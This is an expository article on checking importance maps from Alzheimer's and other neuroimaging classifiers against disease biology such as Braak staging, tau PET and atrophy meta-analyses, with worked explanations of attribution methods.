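# Checking Importance Scores from Clinical Neuroimaging Networks against Known Disease Biology

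## What is being validated

Researchers train neural networks to recognise brain diseases from medical scans. The most common task is distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people of similar age. Other networks detect multiple sclerosis or autism, or estimate a person's age from the state of the brain. These networks output a prediction, such as the probability of disease, but no reasons for it. Researchers therefore add an explanation method, an algorithm that gives each part of the scan an importance score, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. An importance map shows these scores across the brain, either for one scan or averaged over many.

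An importance map can be wrong, and the usual check is to compare it with what is already known about the disease. For Alzheimer's disease, the comparison focuses mainly on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that memory depends on and that shrinks early in the illness. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, reviewed 75 studies. In 26, the researchers did not validate their explanations. In 31, they validated them only qualitatively, often by matching the highlighted regions to earlier publications, and in 18 they made a quantitative comparison.

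Researchers still reason this way. *EigenGradCAM with AugSmooth* (Azam, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) found high scores in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex and concluded that the network's decision-making is "clinically sound". *ADD-Net+* (Adeyemi, 2026) and *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) drew much the same conclusion from similar maps.

### The scans and the cohort

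Most of these networks work on structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which produces a three-dimensional image of the brain's anatomy made up of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. In a T1-weighted scan, the common type, grey matter, white matter and fluid differ clearly in brightness. Atrophy, the loss of brain tissue, appears as smaller regions, thinner cortex and larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Because a scan can contain a million or more voxels, researchers often add up the importance scores within each region of an atlas. An atlas is a standard brain divided into labelled regions, and software aligns every scan to it.

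Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen over time, which researchers use to infer which brain regions are active together. According to the review *Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease*, disturbances in these networks of regions often come before gross atrophy. Positron emission tomography (PET) measures where a radioactive tracer collects. Depending on the tracer, it shows how much sugar the tissue burns or where there are deposits of amyloid or tau, the two proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease.

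Much of the data comes from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). This public-private project started in 2003 to test whether repeated scans, biological markers and clinical assessments can together measure how the disease progresses. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 studies in its table of applications, and 19 of them used ADNI.

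### One case, from scan to conclusion

Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) carried out one of the more careful versions of the check in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*. They used T1-weighted scans from 663 ADNI participants: 254 healthy controls, 189 patients with Alzheimer's dementia and 220 with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, a memory loss that falls short of dementia and often precedes it. They pooled the two patient groups and trained the network to distinguish patients from healthy controls. Software extracted the grey matter from each scan and aligned it to a template. The researchers then used the healthy participants' scans to estimate how each voxel varies with age, sex, head size and scanner field strength, and subtracted those effects from everyone's images.

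The images went into a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters (here 3 by 3 by 3 voxels) across the whole image, so that a local pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a probability for each diagnosis. Training adjusts all of the network's roughly 700,000 parameters, including the filters, until the outputs fit the diagnoses. No step of the training singles out the hippocampus, so its appearance in the map is impressive.

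Dyrba and colleagues tested the network on 1,655 further people from three cohorts. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control. For dementia, the network reached 0.91, 0.95 and 0.95, while hippocampal volume alone reached 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94.

The researchers made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network's layers to divide the output score among the voxels. In the average maps, scores were highest in the medial temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. The researchers also summed each person's scores within the hippocampus and compared the total with hippocampal volume. In the German cohort the correlation was −0.87, meaning that people with a smaller hippocampus tended to have higher scores there. They concluded that the high hippocampal scores and the performance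 of the convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in outside samples "support the validity of the CNN models".

The same paper also uses the correlation with volume elsewhere to test whether the *maps* are valid. It therefore relies on a single number to validate both the explanation and the network, although either can be wrong without the other.

### Three claims in one conclusion

"The network has learned the disease" contains at least three claims.

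A map is faithful if it reflects what the network used. In the case above, this means that the network's output depends on the hippocampal voxels about as much as the scores indicate. One way to test this is to change the hippocampus in a scan and see whether the output changes. Dyrba and colleagues ran a limited version of this test. They took the scan of one healthy person, moved a 30-millimetre cube through the brain, halved the grey-matter intensity inside it and recorded the predicted probability of disease at each position. The probability rose in about the places that the average map had marked. This is evidence of faithfulness, but it comes from a single person, as they point out, and a cube of that size includes a good deal of tissue around the hippocampus.

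Biological validity is the claim that what the network used is an effect of the disease. It fails when the network relies on a confound, a variable such as age, site or scanner that is related to both the scan and the diagnosis, or on any other shortcut, meaning a predictive cue that is not the disease effect of interest. Removing the effects of age and field strength bears on this claim, as does testing in outside cohorts, and neither check depends on having an importance map. Munroe and colleagues use the term a little differently, for explanations that capture the underlying biological or pathological process. That definition is too broad, because a textbook drawing of typical Alzheimer's atrophy would meet it despite having no connection to any network. It is clearer to assess the biological validity of the features the model used and the faithfulness of the map.

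An importance map is plausible if it fits what experts already believe about the disease. For Alzheimer's disease, those beliefs come from decades of imaging and from post-mortem work such as Braak staging, which orders brain regions by when tau pathology reaches them.

The distinction used here between faithfulness and plausibility comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language-processing models and builds on earlier uses of both terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether it is faithful or whether the model was correct.

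Two of their guidelines apply to the hippocampus check. The first is that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. The second is that it should not use "gold labels", which are answers people supply in advance, because these bring in beliefs about what the model *should* do. A reference map is a map of where a disease affects the brain, which researchers take from other evidence and use to judge an importance map. That makes it a gold label. By this standard, the comparison with known biology measures plausibility, and a correlation coefficient only makes that measurement more precise.

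The correlation of −0.87 is slightly better evidence than this suggests. A fixed textbook picture could not produce it, because the scores had to follow differences between individual people. But layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the network's output score over the voxels, so people whom the network rates as ill get more importance across the whole brain, and people with a small hippocampus tend to get such ratings. Dyrba and colleagues report that hippocampal volume correlated at −0.62 with the importance of the entire brain. Only the gap between −0.62 and −0.87 is specific to the hippocampus. Such agreement can still be some evidence that the maps are faithful, if unfaithful maps would seldom show it.

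An explanation can also be plausible but wrong about the patient. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) took 307 ADNI participants with complete records, hid some of the more expensive tests, such as amyloid PET, and used five standard strategies to handle the gaps. Between 12% and 23% of the total importance then went to tests that the model had never received. A high score for amyloid PET would look right to a neurologist, but here it belonged to a stand-in for a missing result. Kamalov could show this by restoring the hidden values and seeing how the prediction changed.

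### Four situations that can produce the same map

Faithfulness and biological validity can each hold or fail, which gives four combinations. In each hypothetical example below, the importance map is centred on the hippocampus.

| | The model uses an effect of the disease | The model uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **The map is faithful** | The network measures hippocampal shrinkage that Alzheimer's disease has caused, and the map marks the hippocampus. | The patients in the data are older than the controls. The network estimates age from the hippocampus, which also shrinks in normal ageing, and the map correctly marks the hippocampus. |
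| **The map is not faithful** | The network relies on thinning of the parietal cortex, a real disease effect. The explanation method favours sharp edges and marks the hippocampus, which lies next to dark fluid. | Most patients were scanned on one machine, and the network picks up its faint blur across the whole image. The same preference for edges puts the high scores on the hippocampus. |

An expert who sees only the map would approve it in all four cases. The conclusion that the network has learned the disease, and that the map shows how, is true in the top left cell alone. (The top right cell is no charge against Dyrba and colleagues, whose training groups had nearly the same average age, 75.4 years for controls and 75.0 for dementia.)

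The table is a simplification. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist. A network can also use atrophy and scanner traces together, and it is sometimes hard to say which column a feature belongs to. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. The researchers trained the same type of network on differently prepared ADNI scans of 159 patients and 201 matched controls. Accuracy was 81.6% after skull-stripping, the routine step in which software removes everything that is not brain. It stayed between 78% and 82% when they also reduced the images to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. Without skull-stripping, accuracy on the ordinary scans was 71.1%. The importance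 scores were concentrated at the edge of the brain, and the researchers concluded that the networks were exploiting a contour that the preprocessing had introduced. They seem right that the cue is artificial, but the outline of a brain also reflects how far the brain has shrunk, so part of the information in it may well come from the disease.

Doubts about the rows of the table also arise in practice. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate age from brain scans and compared its importance maps in people with multiple sclerosis and in controls. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the ventricles were more important in the patients than in the controls. With SmoothGrad, which averages the network's sensitivity over many slightly noisy copies of a scan, they were less important. The network and the scans were the same,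 so at least one of the maps is wrong. Ventricles do enlarge in multiple sclerosis, so a plausibility check would probably favour the map from layer-wise relevance propagation. But SmoothGrad was more accurate in tasks designed so that the location of the predictive signal was known in advance. Siegel and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, which is that nobody can tell an incorrect explanation from a correct picture of a network that relies on a shortcut without knowing where the signal is.

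### Who needs which claim

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) describe a clinician deciding how to treat one patient. A network gives the patient an 89% probability of Alzheimer's disease, which is little to base treatment on, and a map with high scores in the hippocampus then allows a much more informed decision. The map helps only if it is faithful for this patient. Otherwise it adds no evidence beyond the 89%, though it appears to. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

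A clinician could also take high scores in a person's hippocampus as a sign that it is diseased. Whether that is reasonable depends on the method. Böhle and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation and found little importance for Alzheimer's disease in healthy people. *AdaptAD* (2026) uses a gradient-based method, and its maps of 222 correctly classified healthy people also highlighted the ventricles and the hippocampus, though less strongly than patients' maps did.

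For a scientist who hopes to find new biomarkers, plausibility can be an obstacle. Böhle and colleagues suggest that importance maps might reveal unknown markers, and Dyrba and colleagues hope the maps will help distinguish types of dementia that still lack clear criteria. Such a discovery would put high scores somewhere unexpected, and a check that rewards agreement with the literature would count it as an error. The scientist therefore has to establish faithfulness and biological validity without relying on the expected answer. A region with a low score may also still be diseased, because, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out, a network may need only a few regions, for instance in the medial temporal lobe, to reach its best performance.

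An auditor deciding whether a hospital can rely on the network looks for shortcuts. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues recall a well-known demonstration in which researchers trained a classifier on photographs where the wolves always stood in snow and the huskies never did. An explanation method showed that the classifier relied on the background. They also cite networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from areas outside the lungs. The maps that exposed these shortcuts were faithful but implausible.

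A plausible importance map does not always show that a network has learned signs of disease. Adeyemi used 6,400 brain slices from a public dataset without patient identifiers, so slices from the same person may be in both the training and test data, as the paper acknowledges. A network could then perform well on the test data partly by recognising individual people. High importance scores in the hippocampus would not rule this out, because the hippocampus also differs from person to person.

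## Biomarkers, staging schemes and meta-analyses as the reference

For Alzheimer's disease, researchers mostly take the reference map from Braak staging, measurements of regional shrinkage, or meta-analyses of earlier MRI comparisons. None of these was designed to evaluate neural networks, and a sound network's importance scores can differ from any of them.

### Braak staging at autopsy

Heiko and Eva Braak published their staging scheme in 1991. It tracks neurofibrillary tangles, the clumps of abnormal tau that form inside nerve cells, and it rests on the finding that tangles reach brain regions in a fairly predictable order. Braak, Alafuzoff and colleagues (2006), in *Staging of Alzheimer disease-associated neurofibrillary pathology using paraffin sections and immunocytochemistry*, adapted the scheme for routine laboratories. A pathologist cuts two small blocks of tissue from the temporal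 lobe and one from the occipital lobe, slices them thinly and applies an antibody that stains abnormal tau. The stage depends on how far the staining extends:

- Stage I: the transentorhinal region, a small strip of cortex on the inner side of the temporal lobe
- Stage II: the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, with the first affected cells in the hippocampus
- Stage III: the fusiform and lingual gyri, on the underside of the brain
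- Stage IV: more of the temporal lobe, up to the middle temporal gyrus, and the insula
- Stage V: the association areas of the frontal, parietal and occipital lobes
- Stage VI: the primary sensory and motor areas, including the primary visual cortex

The pathologist judges the location of the tau but does not measure its amount. The three blocks contain no frontal or parietal tissue, so a diagnosis of stage V implies tau in lobes that nobody has examined. Braak and colleagues themselves call every staging procedure an artificial construct, because the disease progresses continuously.

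The stage tracks the amount of tau only loosely. In *Association of in vivo retention of [18F] flortaucipir PET with tau neuropathology*, Freiburghaus, Pawlik and colleagues (2024) studied 63 people who had a tau PET scan near the end of life and whose brains were later autopsied. They note that a region can count as positive if it has just one or a few tangles. In the temporal lobe, less than 0.85% of the tissue area stained for tau in people in stages I to IV, while the percentage varied widely among people in stages V and VI. The PET signal rose roughly linearly with the measured amount of tau, but not with the stage.

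Correlating importance scores with region numbers from I to VI measures how closely importance follows the order in which tau reaches the regions. That order differs from the amount of tau in a patient with dementia, and even more from the amount of tissue the patient has lost.

### Staging living people with PET

Tau PET allows similar staging during life. Software divides the tracer's signal in each region by the signal in part of the cerebellum, which contains very little tau. A region counts as positive when this ratio exceeds a cut-off. In *Biomarker modeling of Alzheimer's disease using PET-based Braak staging*, Therriault, Pascoal and colleagues (2022) set the cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations above the average of healthy young adults. For instance, if young adults averaged 1.00 in a region with a standard deviation of 0.08, an older person would be positive there above 1.20. The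 person's stage is the latest one whose regions are positive. In *Hemispheric lateralization of Tau associations with visual and verbal memory*, Fernández Arias, Aumont and colleagues (2026) used the same cut-off but stated the rule more strictly, requiring the regions of all earlier stages to be positive too.

These data support the order reasonably well. Therriault and colleagues staged 324 people and rescanned 159 of them after one or two years. Over one year, 92% stayed at the same stage, nearly all the others moved up by one, and one person moved down. Nobody in stages V and VI had normal cognition, whereas people in stages I and II could.

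Braak's regions come from microscopic anatomy, so researchers have to translate them into MRI atlas regions. In *The Use of Tau PET to Stage Alzheimer Disease*, Macedo, Tissot and colleagues (2023) reviewed 21 studies and found that the translations differ most for stages IV and V. The table compares the definition of Therriault and colleagues with that of Feizpour, Doecke and colleagues (2024), who used PET stages to evaluate a blood test in *Detection and staging of Alzheimer's disease by plasma pTau217*. Both groups used the tracer MK6240.

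| | Therriault and colleagues | Feizpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage I** | Transentorhinal cortex | Entorhinal cortex |
| **Stage II** | Entorhinal cortex, hippocampus | Hippocampus |
| **Stage III** | Amygdala; parahippocampal, fusiform and lingual gyri | The same regions |
| **Stage IV** | Insula, inferior and lateral temporal cortex, posterior cingulate, inferior parietal cortex | Insula, inferior and middle temporal cortex, temporal pole, posterior and anterior cingulate, thalamus |
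| **Stage V** | Most of the frontal lobe, superior temporal and superior parietal cortex, supramarginal gyrus, precuneus, lateral occipital cortex, anterior cingulate, cuneus | Most of the frontal lobe, superior temporal and superior parietal cortex, supramarginal gyrus, precuneus, lateral occipital cortex, inferior parietal cortex, parts of the basal ganglia |
| **Stage VI** | Precentral, postcentral and paracentral gyri, pericalcarine cortex | The same regions and the cuneus |
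| **Cut-off** | 2.5 standard deviations above healthy young adults | 2.5 standard deviations above cognitively healthy older people without amyloid |
| **Positive regions out of order** | The latest positive region sets the stage | The person counts as "Atypical" and has no stage |

High importance in the anterior cingulate would thus fit stage IV by one definition and stage V by the other. Studies also disagree on whether the cuneus, part of the occipital lobe, belongs in stage V or VI. Macedo and colleagues noticed that studies with newer tracers put it in stage V and studies with older tracers put it in stage VI. But Feizpour and colleagues used a newer tracer and still chose stage VI, so the tracer cannot be the whole explanation.

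The first two stages are hard to separate with PET. The images in Therriault and colleagues' study had a resolution of about 8 millimetres, but the transentorhinal and entorhinal regions were within 2 millimetres of each other in places. They concede that the hippocampal signal may be what distinguishes stage I from stage II in their data.

The share of people who don't follow the Braak order depends heavily on the method. A 2025 conference abstract, *Head‐to‐head in vivo Braak staging with MK6240 and Flortaucipir*, reports on 437 people who were scanned with both tracers and staged using four ways of setting the cut-off. Depending on the tracer and the cut-off, 63% to 94% of them followed the order, and the two tracers agreed on the stage in only 56% to 76% of cases. Another abstract, *Aβ‐dependent trajectories of Braak stages for MK6240 and Flortaucipir tau PET*, relates tau to the amount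 of amyloid in the brain, which tends to build up as the disease advances. With MK6240, the stage IV regions became positive at a lower amyloid level than the stage III regions.

Feizpour and colleagues excluded their "Atypical" patients when they tested how well the blood test separated the stages. That is defensible in a study of a blood test, but a reference map built from the remaining patients would make the order look more consistent than it is.

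### Several patterns of spread

Many of the departures from the Braak order follow patterns of their own. Vogel, Young and Oxtoby (2021), in *Four distinct trajectories of tau deposition identified in Alzheimer’s disease*, applied an algorithm called SuStaIn to tau PET scans of 1,143 people. The algorithm assumes that each person is somewhere along one of several sequences of regional change, and it searches for the sequences that best explain all the scans together. It can do this with one scan per person, because different people are at different points. In 700 people there was no abnormal tau signal. The other 443 fell into four groups:

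- 32.7% had a limbic pattern, which resembles the Braak sequence.
- 30.5% had a posterior pattern, which starts in the occipital lobe and moves forward.
- 19.0% had a pattern that starts in the left temporal lobe.
- 17.8% had a pattern dominated by the parietal lobe, with relatively little tau in the medial temporal lobe.

The groups seem to be more than noise. Vogel and colleagues replicated them with a different tracer. The 2025 review *Connectome-based biophysical models of pathological protein spreading in neurodegenerative diseases* reports that 88.5% of 513 people with follow-up scans kept the same subtype. The number of groups and the borders between them are less certain. *Tau topography subtypes account for clinical heterogeneity and longitudinal trajectories* (2026) used the same algorithm on 359 people with early-onset disease and found three subtypes, the largest of which began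 in temporoparietal areas. In *Visual classification of tau‐PET detects four subtypes with different long‐term outcomes*, clinicians sorted the scans of 245 memory-clinic patients by eye. They agreed well with each other (a kappa above 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with the algorithm (0.39).

Therriault and colleagues found the Braak order in almost everyone, while Vogel and colleagues found a Braak-like pattern in a third of people with tau. The two results can be reconciled because PET staging requires only that the earlier regions are above their cut-offs, not that they contain the most tau. A person with heavy occipital tau and a little in the hippocampus can pass every cut-off in turn and receive an ordinary Braak stage. Vogel and colleagues' finding is probably more relevant for judging importance maps, because an importance map is a pattern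 of high and low values.

A single reference map averages over these patterns. Suppose a network bases its diagnosis of a patient with the parietal pattern on the parietal lobe, and a faithful explanation method shows this. The explanation would match a reference map centred on the hippocampus poorly, and an unfaithful one that ranked the hippocampus first for every patient would match it better. Averaging the importance maps over many patients only hides the problem, because the average may match the reference even if few of the individual maps do.

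### Shrinkage as the reference

Volumes and cortical thickness are closer to the information a network receives from a T1-weighted scan. Software such as FreeSurfer outlines structures like the hippocampus and measures their volume, which researchers then correct for head size. It also traces the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex and measures the distance between them. Researchers turn these measurements into a reference map by comparing patients with controls in each region, usually expressing the difference in standard deviations. In Therriault and colleagues' data, mean hippocampal volume was 3.54 cm³ in cognitively healthy people, 3.29 cm³ in people with mild cognitive impairment and 2.84 cm³ in people with Alzheimer's dementia. The mean was about 0.6 standard deviations below the healthy group's in mild cognitive impairment and about 1.6 below in dementia.

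Such a map leaves out everything that an atlas region averages away, such as loss in one part of the hippocampus, and everything other than size, such as changes in the white matter or in image contrast. It is also unspecific, because ageing is not the only other cause of a small hippocampus. Of the 63 people whom Freiburghaus and colleagues examined, 23 had deposits of TDP-43, another protein that goes along with volume loss in the medial temporal lobe. (A reference drawn from the cohort on which the network was trained adds a further problem of circularity.)

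Meta-analyses avoid relying on a single cohort. They combine studies that use voxel-based morphometry, which compares slightly blurred, aligned grey-matter images of patients and controls at every voxel. A published study typically lists the coordinates of the peaks, the points where the difference was statistically strongest. The most common way to combine these lists is activation likelihood estimation, so named because it was developed for functional imaging.

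The method replaces each reported peak with a three-dimensional bell curve, to allow for uncertainty about its exact position. The curve is narrower for larger studies. Each study then has a probability at every voxel that one of its peaks truly lies there, and the combined value for a voxel is

ALE = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities from the n studies. If three studies give 0.02, 0.01 and 0 at some voxel, the result is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 1, or about 0.03. Researchers compare these values with what they would get if the peaks were scattered at random through the grey matter, and they keep the clusters that chance would rarely produce.

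This formula does not include the size of the tissue loss. A region where patients have lost 25% of their grey matter scores no higher than one where they have lost 5%, if both produce a peak in the same number of equally large studies. A high value means that many studies put a peak in about the same place. Studies that found no difference contribute no peaks, and studies that measured only the hippocampus are normally excluded because their peaks could not have been anywhere else. A broad area of moderate loss can be reduced to a few points in a table, and it can be missing from the final map if different studies put those points in different places. Small structures with consistent loss, like the hippocampus, tend to get high values.

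The overlap score between an importance map and a meta-analysis measures how well the map matches the places where studies agree. The meta-analysis is a useful summary of the literature, but a low score in a region outside its clusters is weak evidence that the disease spares that region.

### How well MRI reveals tau

When researchers judge an MRI network by Braak stages, they assume that atrophy follows tau closely enough for the order in which tau spreads to indicate the order in which regions atrophy. This assumption has some support. *Structural MRI signature predicts tau staging in Alzheimer's disease* (Pulze, Garbarino and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which grey-matter loss on MRI mirrored the Braak stages found at autopsy, and it examines how much can be inferred about one person's tau from an MRI scan.

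One study used data from 378 ADNI participants, 273 with mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's disease and 105 with dementia, who each had an MRI and a tau PET scan within six months of each other. It measured cortical thickness in 68 regions, condensed the measurements into 21 composite variables and fitted linear models to predict the tau signal in each group of Braak regions. It tested the models by predicting each person's tau from a model fitted to the other 377. The models explained 47% of the variation in tau in the Braak I region, 56% in the regions of stages III and IV, and 53% in those of stages V and VI. For distinguishing people with high tau from those with low tau, the area under the curve was 0.70 in the Braak I region and 0.89 in the regions of stages V and VI.

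Only 37 people had high tau in the late regions, so the 0.89 figure is uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.82 to 0.96. Pulze and colleagues did not test the models in an outside cohort, and they describe the result as a proof of concept for people with a confirmed diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

The weak result for Braak I has two possible explanations. Pulze and colleagues attribute it to tau arriving in a region well before the tissue visibly shrinks. But they used the PET tracer flortaucipir, and Freiburghaus and colleagues found no correlation between the flortaucipir signal and the amount of tau in people at stages I to IV. MRI may therefore seem to predict early tau poorly partly because PET measures it poorly. Under either explanation, a mismatch between an MRI network's importance map and the order of the early stages does not show that the network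 is wrong.

The study provides more support for using tau schemes as a reference in advanced disease, because widespread tau leaves a pattern that MRI can detect. However, the way the models use that pattern complicates the comparison. They associated high tau with thin posterior cortex, as expected, but also with *preserved* cortex towards the front of the brain. Every model gave a strong weight of this second kind to the precentral gyrus, which contains the primary motor cortex and is among the last regions that tau reaches (stage VI in both definitions in the table).

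These models are linear, so the weights are exactly what the models compute, and an explanation method can't have produced the effect. Age might account for part of it, since the people with high tau in the late regions were five years younger on average and Pulze and colleagues did not correct thickness for age. Age can't account for all of it, because the tau-positive people in the Braak I comparison were slightly older. The researchers suggest that an intact motor cortex next to a thin posterior cortex marks the typical Alzheimer's pattern, and they warn that a positive weight does not mean tau accumulates there. A check based on the Braak order would score these models lower for relying on the motor cortex, although they predict tau fairly well.

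### The first regions and the most useful ones

A classifier needs the regions that best separate the two groups it was trained on, and these may not be the regions the disease affects first. For example, tau reaches the entorhinal and transentorhinal regions first, but by stage IV they are about as full of it as they will ever be. Braak and colleagues therefore instruct pathologists not to use these regions to distinguish stage V from stage VI, a decision that depends mainly on the visual cortex.

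Early regions can also be poor at separating patients from healthy people, because some healthy people already have tau there. Therriault and colleagues found stages I and II in people with and without amyloid, and suggest that tau in these regions can come with ageing alone. In Alzheimer's disease the hippocampus is affected early and also shrinks badly, so it is easy to overlook the difference between the two.

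Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' point that a network may need only a few regions can be shown with two regions. Suppose patients fall below controls by d₁ standard deviations in the first and d₂ in the second, and let r be the correlation between the regions within each group. If the measurements are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the best linear rule weights the first region in proportion to d₁ − r·d₂ and the second in proportion to d₂ − r·d₁. If the hippocampus differs by 1.5 standard deviations, a parietal region differs by 0.9, and the correlation is 0.6, the weights are proportional to 0.96 and 0. The ideal classifier gives no weight to the parietal region, even though it has shrunk in patients, because it adds no information beyond that from the hippocampus. With a higher correlation, the parietal weight becomes negative, and thicker parietal cortex counts as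 a sign of disease.

A deep network is nonlinear and may well rely on several redundant regions at once, but nothing in its training objective requires it to rank regions by how early or how badly the disease affects them.

The importance map that a staging scheme predicts therefore depends on who the patients and controls are. If the patients are at stage III and the controls have no tau, the informative regions should lie in and around the medial temporal lobe, provided those regions have already begun to shrink. If the patients have dementia and are mostly at stage V or VI, nearly the whole cortex differs from that of the controls, so the order in which tau arrived is little help in predicting which regions the network should rely on. Training the same type of network on groups at successive stages and checking whether the importance moves outward from the temporal lobe would be a much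 stricter test than finding the hippocampus at the top of one map from one dementia classifier.

Autism and schizophrenia have no counterpart to Braak staging because neither has a known protein deposit that spreads through the brain in a set order. The remaining references are group comparisons, which show much smaller differences. The ENIGMA consortium, which pools scans from sites worldwide, has reported average regional differences of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in autism and 0.5 in schizophrenia, compared with 1.6 for the hippocampus in Alzheimer's dementia. Years of antipsychotic medication may account for some of the difference in schizophrenia. Published autism studies disagree about which regions differ and sometimes about whether they are larger or smaller, so a researcher can usually find a paper to support a given importance map.

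## How importance scores for brain regions are computed

An importance map depends on its makers' choices as much as a reference map does. Researchers choose an explanation method, a way of combining a million voxel scores into one score per region, and usually a baseline for the method to compare the scan with. Each choice can change which region scores highest, even if the network and the scan stay the same.

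Different calculations of importance can all be correct and still rank the same voxels differently. For example, a toy network has the output f = 2a + 0.5b, where a and b are the brightness of two voxels. One patient has a = 1 and b = 6, so the output is 5. The output is more sensitive to a, because one extra unit of a adds 2 and one extra unit of b adds only 0.5. But b contributes more to this patient's output, supplying 3 of the 5 points. If an average healthy person has a = 0.5 and b = 5.6, their output is 3.8, and a accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points by which the patient's output is higher.

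In the formulas below, x is a scan, xᵢ is the brightness of voxel i, and f(x) is the output to explain, usually the network's score for Alzheimer's disease.

### Gradients

The simplest importance score is the gradient,

Sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The gradient at voxel i is how fast the network's output changes when that voxel becomes slightly brighter and all other voxels stay the same. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every voxel. The resulting map shows where a small change would affect the output most, and computing it requires no baseline.

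Munroe and colleagues describe two weaknesses. One is saturation: when a network is already nearly certain, the gradient can be close to zero even at the voxels that made it certain. The other is that neighbouring voxels of almost the same brightness can have very different gradients, which makes the map look like noise. SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the scan reduces the second problem. With n copies and random noise εₖ in copy k, the score is

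Sᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ.

SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity and needs no baseline, but it assumes that the noisy copies stay close enough to real scans for their gradients to be meaningful. It did well in ground-truth tests by Siegel and colleagues, who find this assumption easier to defend than an arbitrary baseline.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the voxel's brightness:

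Sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The maps look sharper, although Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues remark that the original paper gives no strong argument for why they are better. In a linear network, the score is exactly the voxel's contribution compared with an image of zeros (the 2 and the 3 in the toy example). The method therefore has an implicit baseline of zero.

Integrated gradients makes the baseline explicit. The user picks a baseline image x′, and the method follows a straight line from x′ to the scan, averaging the gradient along the way:

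Sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Software approximates the integral with an average over a few dozen or more blended images. The scores of all voxels add up to f(x) − f(x′), so each score is a voxel's share of the difference between the scan's output and the baseline's. Averaging the gradient along the path solves the saturation problem. Suppose the output equals a damage measure t until t reaches 1, and then stays at 1. A patient with t = 4 has a gradient of zero. But on the path from 0 to 4, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.25. Multiplying this by 4 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output.

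### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In layer-wise relevance propagation, each node passes its share of the output score, called its relevance, back to the nodes that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If zᵢⱼ is the activation of node i times the weight of its connection to node j, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The inner sum runs over all nodes k that feed node j. The method conserves total relevance from layer to layer, so the voxel scores add up to the output. Böhle and colleagues write that the map shows "what speaks for AD in this particular patient", whereas a gradient shows which change in the voxels would alter the outcome most.

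The basic rule breaks down when the contributions to a node nearly cancel, because the denominator approaches zero and the relevance explodes. One variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator and gives up exact conservation. Böhle and colleagues used the β-rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(1 + β) · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻] · Rⱼ.

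Suppose a node with relevance 6 received contributions of 6, 3 and −3. The basic rule returns 6, 3 and −3. With β = 0, the β-rule leaves out the negative contribution and returns 4, 2 and 0. With β = 1, it returns 8, 4 and −6, and the total is 6 in all three cases.

Böhle and colleagues preferred β = 0. They reasoned that healthy-looking tissue counts against the diagnosis, so a higher β can cancel the relevance of a small damaged structure with healthy surroundings. Their choice is sensible if the aim is to show every sign of disease, but the map then leaves out the evidence against the diagnosis, which the network did use.

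These formulas contain no baseline, but they also treat zero as a special value. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues cite a proof that the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear activation functions, which include most convolutional networks. In those networks, the basic rule therefore gives an input voxel with the value zero a score of zero. The β-rule does the same, because such a voxel contributes nothing.

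### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the scan. That layer produces a stack of feature maps A₁ to A_K, each a small image of how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over all positions in a feature map to get the map's weight αₖ, and then computes

S = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the diagnosis remains. The resulting map is then enlarged to the size of the scan. It shows roughly where patterns that favour the diagnosis are present, and the implicit baseline is the absence of those patterns.

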